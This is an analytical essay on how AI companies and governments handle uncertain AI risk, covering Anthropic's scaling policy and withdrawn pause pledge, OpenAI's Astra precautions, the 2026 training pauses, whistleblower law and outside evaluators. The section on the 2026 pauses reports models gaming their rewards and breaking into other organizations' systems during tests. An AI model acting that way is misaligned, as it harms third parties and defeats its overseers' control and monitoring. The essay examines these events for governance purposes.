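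This standard makes a false alarm less damaging to the company that raises it. A company that calls its model dangerous is wrong if the model proves harmless, but it can instead say that it can't show the model is safe. That describes the company's own evidence, and a year without harm doesn't refute it. The standard also gives companies a reason to run tests, because they need safeguards until they have ruled the danger out. If they needed safeguards only after someone had demonstrated a danger, they could save money by not looking for one.

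OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra lasted less than four weeks. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had convinced it that the model met the Critical threshold. Anthropic was uncertain about Opus 4 for much longer. More than nine months after that uncertainty began, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, reported that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

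The main objection to the "cannot rule it out" standard is that almost anything can meet it. If testers try 60 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 5%. After 300 straight failures, the limit drops to about 1%. No number of failures can prove that the rate is zero, and the tests cover only the methods that the testers thought of. The public therefore learns little from "we cannot rule it out" unless the company also says what level of risk it was trying to rule out and how hard it tried.

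Anthropic did not apply the standard to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that it released alongside Opus 4 with only its ordinary protections, according to the models' system card. It also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next higher level of protection. But *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly defined that level, although in 2023 it had promised to do so by this stage. A spokesperson replied that a later revision had replaced the promise, but without a public definition, outsiders still could not check what Anthropic had ruled out.

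"We cannot rule it out" is about as hard to refute as Sunak's remark about unlikely but extreme cases, but both companies also took expensive precautions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is a lot of computing power to use for a publicity stunt, though OpenAI did seek some publicity by giving its August statement to a news outlet first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows.

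The standard is less useful for warning others. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high, and he expects AI companies to be in it for a long time. Such a company can add safeguards to its own models, but it will struggle to persuade competitors or legislators to do anything burdensome.

### Promises made in advance

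A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign appears. It could help a leader who fears acting alone. When the sign appears, she can point to a published rule, so she looks less as if she has panicked, even if no competitor has made the same promise. If her competitors have made it too, they should act when she does.

Anthropic published the first such policy for advanced AI in September 2023. The company promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

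Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR, expected the policy to make companies work hard on safeguards because they would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard they had set for themselves. He says a voluntary pause was never the policy's main purpose.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's policy of setting public goals worked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Protecting against them required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and a public goal made the work hard to neglect. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often objected that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without the public goal, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. He helped design the policy, and there is no similar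 company without such a policy to compare with Anthropic, so his account is suggestive evidence at best.

The policy worked less well when the goals were out of reach. People understood the next levels to require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. If Anthropic had announced that a model had reached one of those levels, it would have had to stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

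A harsher promise can make a company's reports less honest. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its AI crosses a certain line. Pausing would cost it 100 units, while wrongly denying that it had crossed the line would cost 300 if outsiders found out. A company that cared only about these costs would tell the truth if the chance of being found out was above one in three. If the pause cost 400, it would deny crossing the line even if it was certain to be caught. This problem arises because the company that has to keep the promise also decides when it applies. Having an outsider decide would reduce the problem without weakening the promise.

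### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky added that most people would probably see a lone pause as crying wolf, because of the grey zone, and that some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone.

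The new policy still promises to delay very capable models in two situations: when Anthropic has a clear lead, and when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise is weakest in a close race, where only the second situation can apply. That condition protects Anthropic from having to delay alone, but one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, all five would be careful enough only about a third of the time.

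Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and regular reports on its models' risks. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February.

Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with openly admitting that it would not keep the pledge, but argued that people had relied on the pledge and that future promises would be harder to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

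Anthropic's defenders replied that the policy had always allowed revisions. Since 2024, an escape clause had also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now said he had meant only that the policy stated them clearly, not that they would never change. Karnofsky had seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the pledge.

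Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still thought something had been lost, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that the risk was unacceptable would attract much less attention if the company released the model anyway.

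The competition argument is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would help. It is a weaker explanation for withdrawing the pledge in 2026, because anyone could have made the same argument in 2023, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known. He attributes the change to lessons the company learned from design flaws. Readers can't easily tell whether commercial pressure also contributed. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so his family would lose money from a long pause. But he had argued for the change inside the company for about a year, and he may well believe all his reasons.

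Thezvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic had paused some of its training anyway, and so had OpenAI. Both did so after their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's posts and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe what each company held back and why.

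| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | It discarded three days of training on one model | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | The break-in and early evidence about Astra |
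| After the incidents reported in late July | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks | The incidents |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | One large training run | It wanted stronger safeguards first |

Public exposure clearly helped at least once. OpenAI's disclosure of its own break-in prompted Anthropic to investigate, and Anthropic then reported three incidents involving its models. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have found them much later or not at all. Exposure may also have made it easier to admit to a pause. Anthropic was the second leading company to reveal one (Nolan 2026), and a company that follows a rival has less reason to fear that it alone will look careless or alarmed.

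But most of these measures came after the harm. Before July, OpenAI closely monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which models could use tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI later said that the safeguards it was already using in its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had a solution but lacked a reason to accept the expense and delay of using it in research.

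Anthropic's record is more mixed, because its February and April measures came before the public incidents. In the spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. But it admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside organizations, and its July incidents happened in one of those outside evaluations. Anthropic also wrote the account of its earlier precautions itself and published it on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along.

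That account includes unflattering details, which make it more believable. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. In some cases, automated monitors had flagged a faulty environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm. The company later acknowledged in its assessment of the incidents that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

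The companies may also have been more worried about lawsuits than about their reputations. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* argues that AI companies were already holding back because they did not want to release products that would "drown them in lawsuits". Since people sue over harm and rarely over excessive caution, this fear mostly discourages misses. It explains delayed releases better than it explains the training pauses, although a model can also damage other people's property before its release. Anthropic gave a more practical reason for its pauses. It had needed time to set up monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments it uses for tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

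The best test of whether the companies are responding to the risk would be a near miss that harms nobody and never becomes public. If they react less strongly than they did in July, they are showing outcome bias or responding to publicity. The precautions for Astra come closest to such a case, since Astra was not involved in the July break-in. But OpenAI adopted them only weeks after it, so we can't tell how strict the company would have been in June. On this evidence, exposure improved the companies' safeguards, but mostly after other organizations had suffered a break-in.

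### Joint letters and protected reports

Employees may see a danger before the public does, but risk their jobs and friendships by warning about it. In July 2026, many of Anthropic's employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. A joint letter spreads the blame if the worry proves unfounded, and a junior employee has little to fear from an employer whose leaders have signed too.

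The same features make a signature less informative. Signing beside one's boss takes less courage, and some people may sign because they feel they should. This letter asked for coordination, which Anthropic said it wanted as soon as possible. Outsiders would have learned more about how worried Anthropic's employees were from a letter urging the company to stop on its own.

Organizers can also keep the names secret until enough people have signed a letter. The five experts in the earlier example, who each put a risk at 19%, stayed silent because nobody would go first. If the letter were published only once all five had signed, none of them would have to go first, and all five would sign. But readers couldn't tell from the letter whether the experts put the risk at 19% or 90%.

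Whistleblower laws reduce a different risk, punishment by an employer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of advanced AI developers who report a serious danger to their managers or the authorities. The standard resembles process accountability, because employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger is real and remain protected if they turn out to be wrong.

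The act is much narrower than the worries people have about AI. It covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, and the danger must be specific and substantial. A researcher with only a general argument that future models could escape human control might not qualify. The act also doesn't cover a report to a newspaper or protect her from colleagues who think she is foolish.

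Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, as the participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments would probably have preferred. Staff can choose who receives their report, and at least one of the options must be an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules help most when the company has broken a definite promise. The policy has contained fewer definite promises since February, so an employee who thinks Anthropic is taking an unacceptable risk may have no violation to report.

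### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can take over part of a company's decision about whether to release a model. A chief executive who delays a model because independent experts found a problem is harder to accuse of panicking, and one who releases a model with their approval has some defence if it later causes harm. Evaluators are also better placed than the company to decide whether its promise to delay a release applies.

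Anthropic's policy sometimes requires an outside reviewer to examine its risk report. The reviewer sees nearly everything, comments publicly on the company's reasoning and says whether the company was justified in withholding information from the public version. Reviewers must protect trade secrets but can otherwise criticize the company freely. According to Williams and Freund, this review is required only when a model is extremely capable and the company has cut a significant amount from the public report. Otherwise, they write, Anthropic is "grading its own homework". A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

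In its research at Anthropic, METR found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, which shows the value of the arrangement. The main weakness is that Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

Evaluators also have reputations to protect. If an evaluator approves a model that later causes a disaster, people will remember. If it objects to a harmless one, the company may not invite it back. A regulator could remove the fear of losing access by choosing the evaluator and guaranteeing its access. But evaluators would still fear blame for a disaster, and if that were their only fear, they might object to nearly everything.

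### Whether governments should ask for probabilities

Governments could also make hedging harder by requiring officials and advisers to state their estimates as numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction would do more harm than good (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

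They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can use the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can offer her own judgement and point to her record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

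A forecaster's record can't settle which estimate to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that the Brier score would need about a trillion questions to reliably identify the better forecaster.

That figure depends heavily on the forecasters answering different questions, because most of the difference in their scores then comes from luck. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned a risk below 1%. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record of even 800 similar risks that bears on extinction, but the lack of relevant questions is a bigger obstacle than the scoring rule.

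Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study or forecast it. They would let governments use forecasts of measurable events, such as AI's effects on employment, where a forecaster's record is evidence of her skill. But they think a government can't justify restricting people's freedom with an estimate that nobody can explain.

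One reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then they can't be confident in their other claim, that restricting AI is unnecessary. They answer a version of this objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. Supporters of restrictions could respond that releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

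Another reader pointed out that the chance of a disaster depends on what people do about it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure they could deflect it, the probability of a collision would be close to zero, but someone would still have to deflect it. An official who gives a low estimate for AI should therefore say which precautions she is assuming. Otherwise, people may treat the estimate as a reason to drop the precautions it depends on.

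Rough estimates can still be good enough for some decisions. In the earlier illustration, Sunak's £100 million was worth spending if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 1.4 million. If the money removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth spending whether the risk was 3% or 0.38%. But suppose a ban on developing more powerful AI would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by at least one percentage point. The ban could be justified if the risk was 3%, but not if it was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against drastic measures, which are the ones they most want to prevent.

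A minister who allows a model's release but refuses to put a number on the risk has still, in effect, judged it low enough. Ford likewise made a decision about swine flu when his adviser called its probability "unknown". The minister could give a range, explain what it is based on and say what would change it. That would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unexplained numbers, but not their doubt that anyone has a sound basis for even a range.

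The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by about 30 governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can make a conditional commitment by preparing measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears. They can also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the "cannot rule out" standard does. Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the company that would have to stop should not make that decision.
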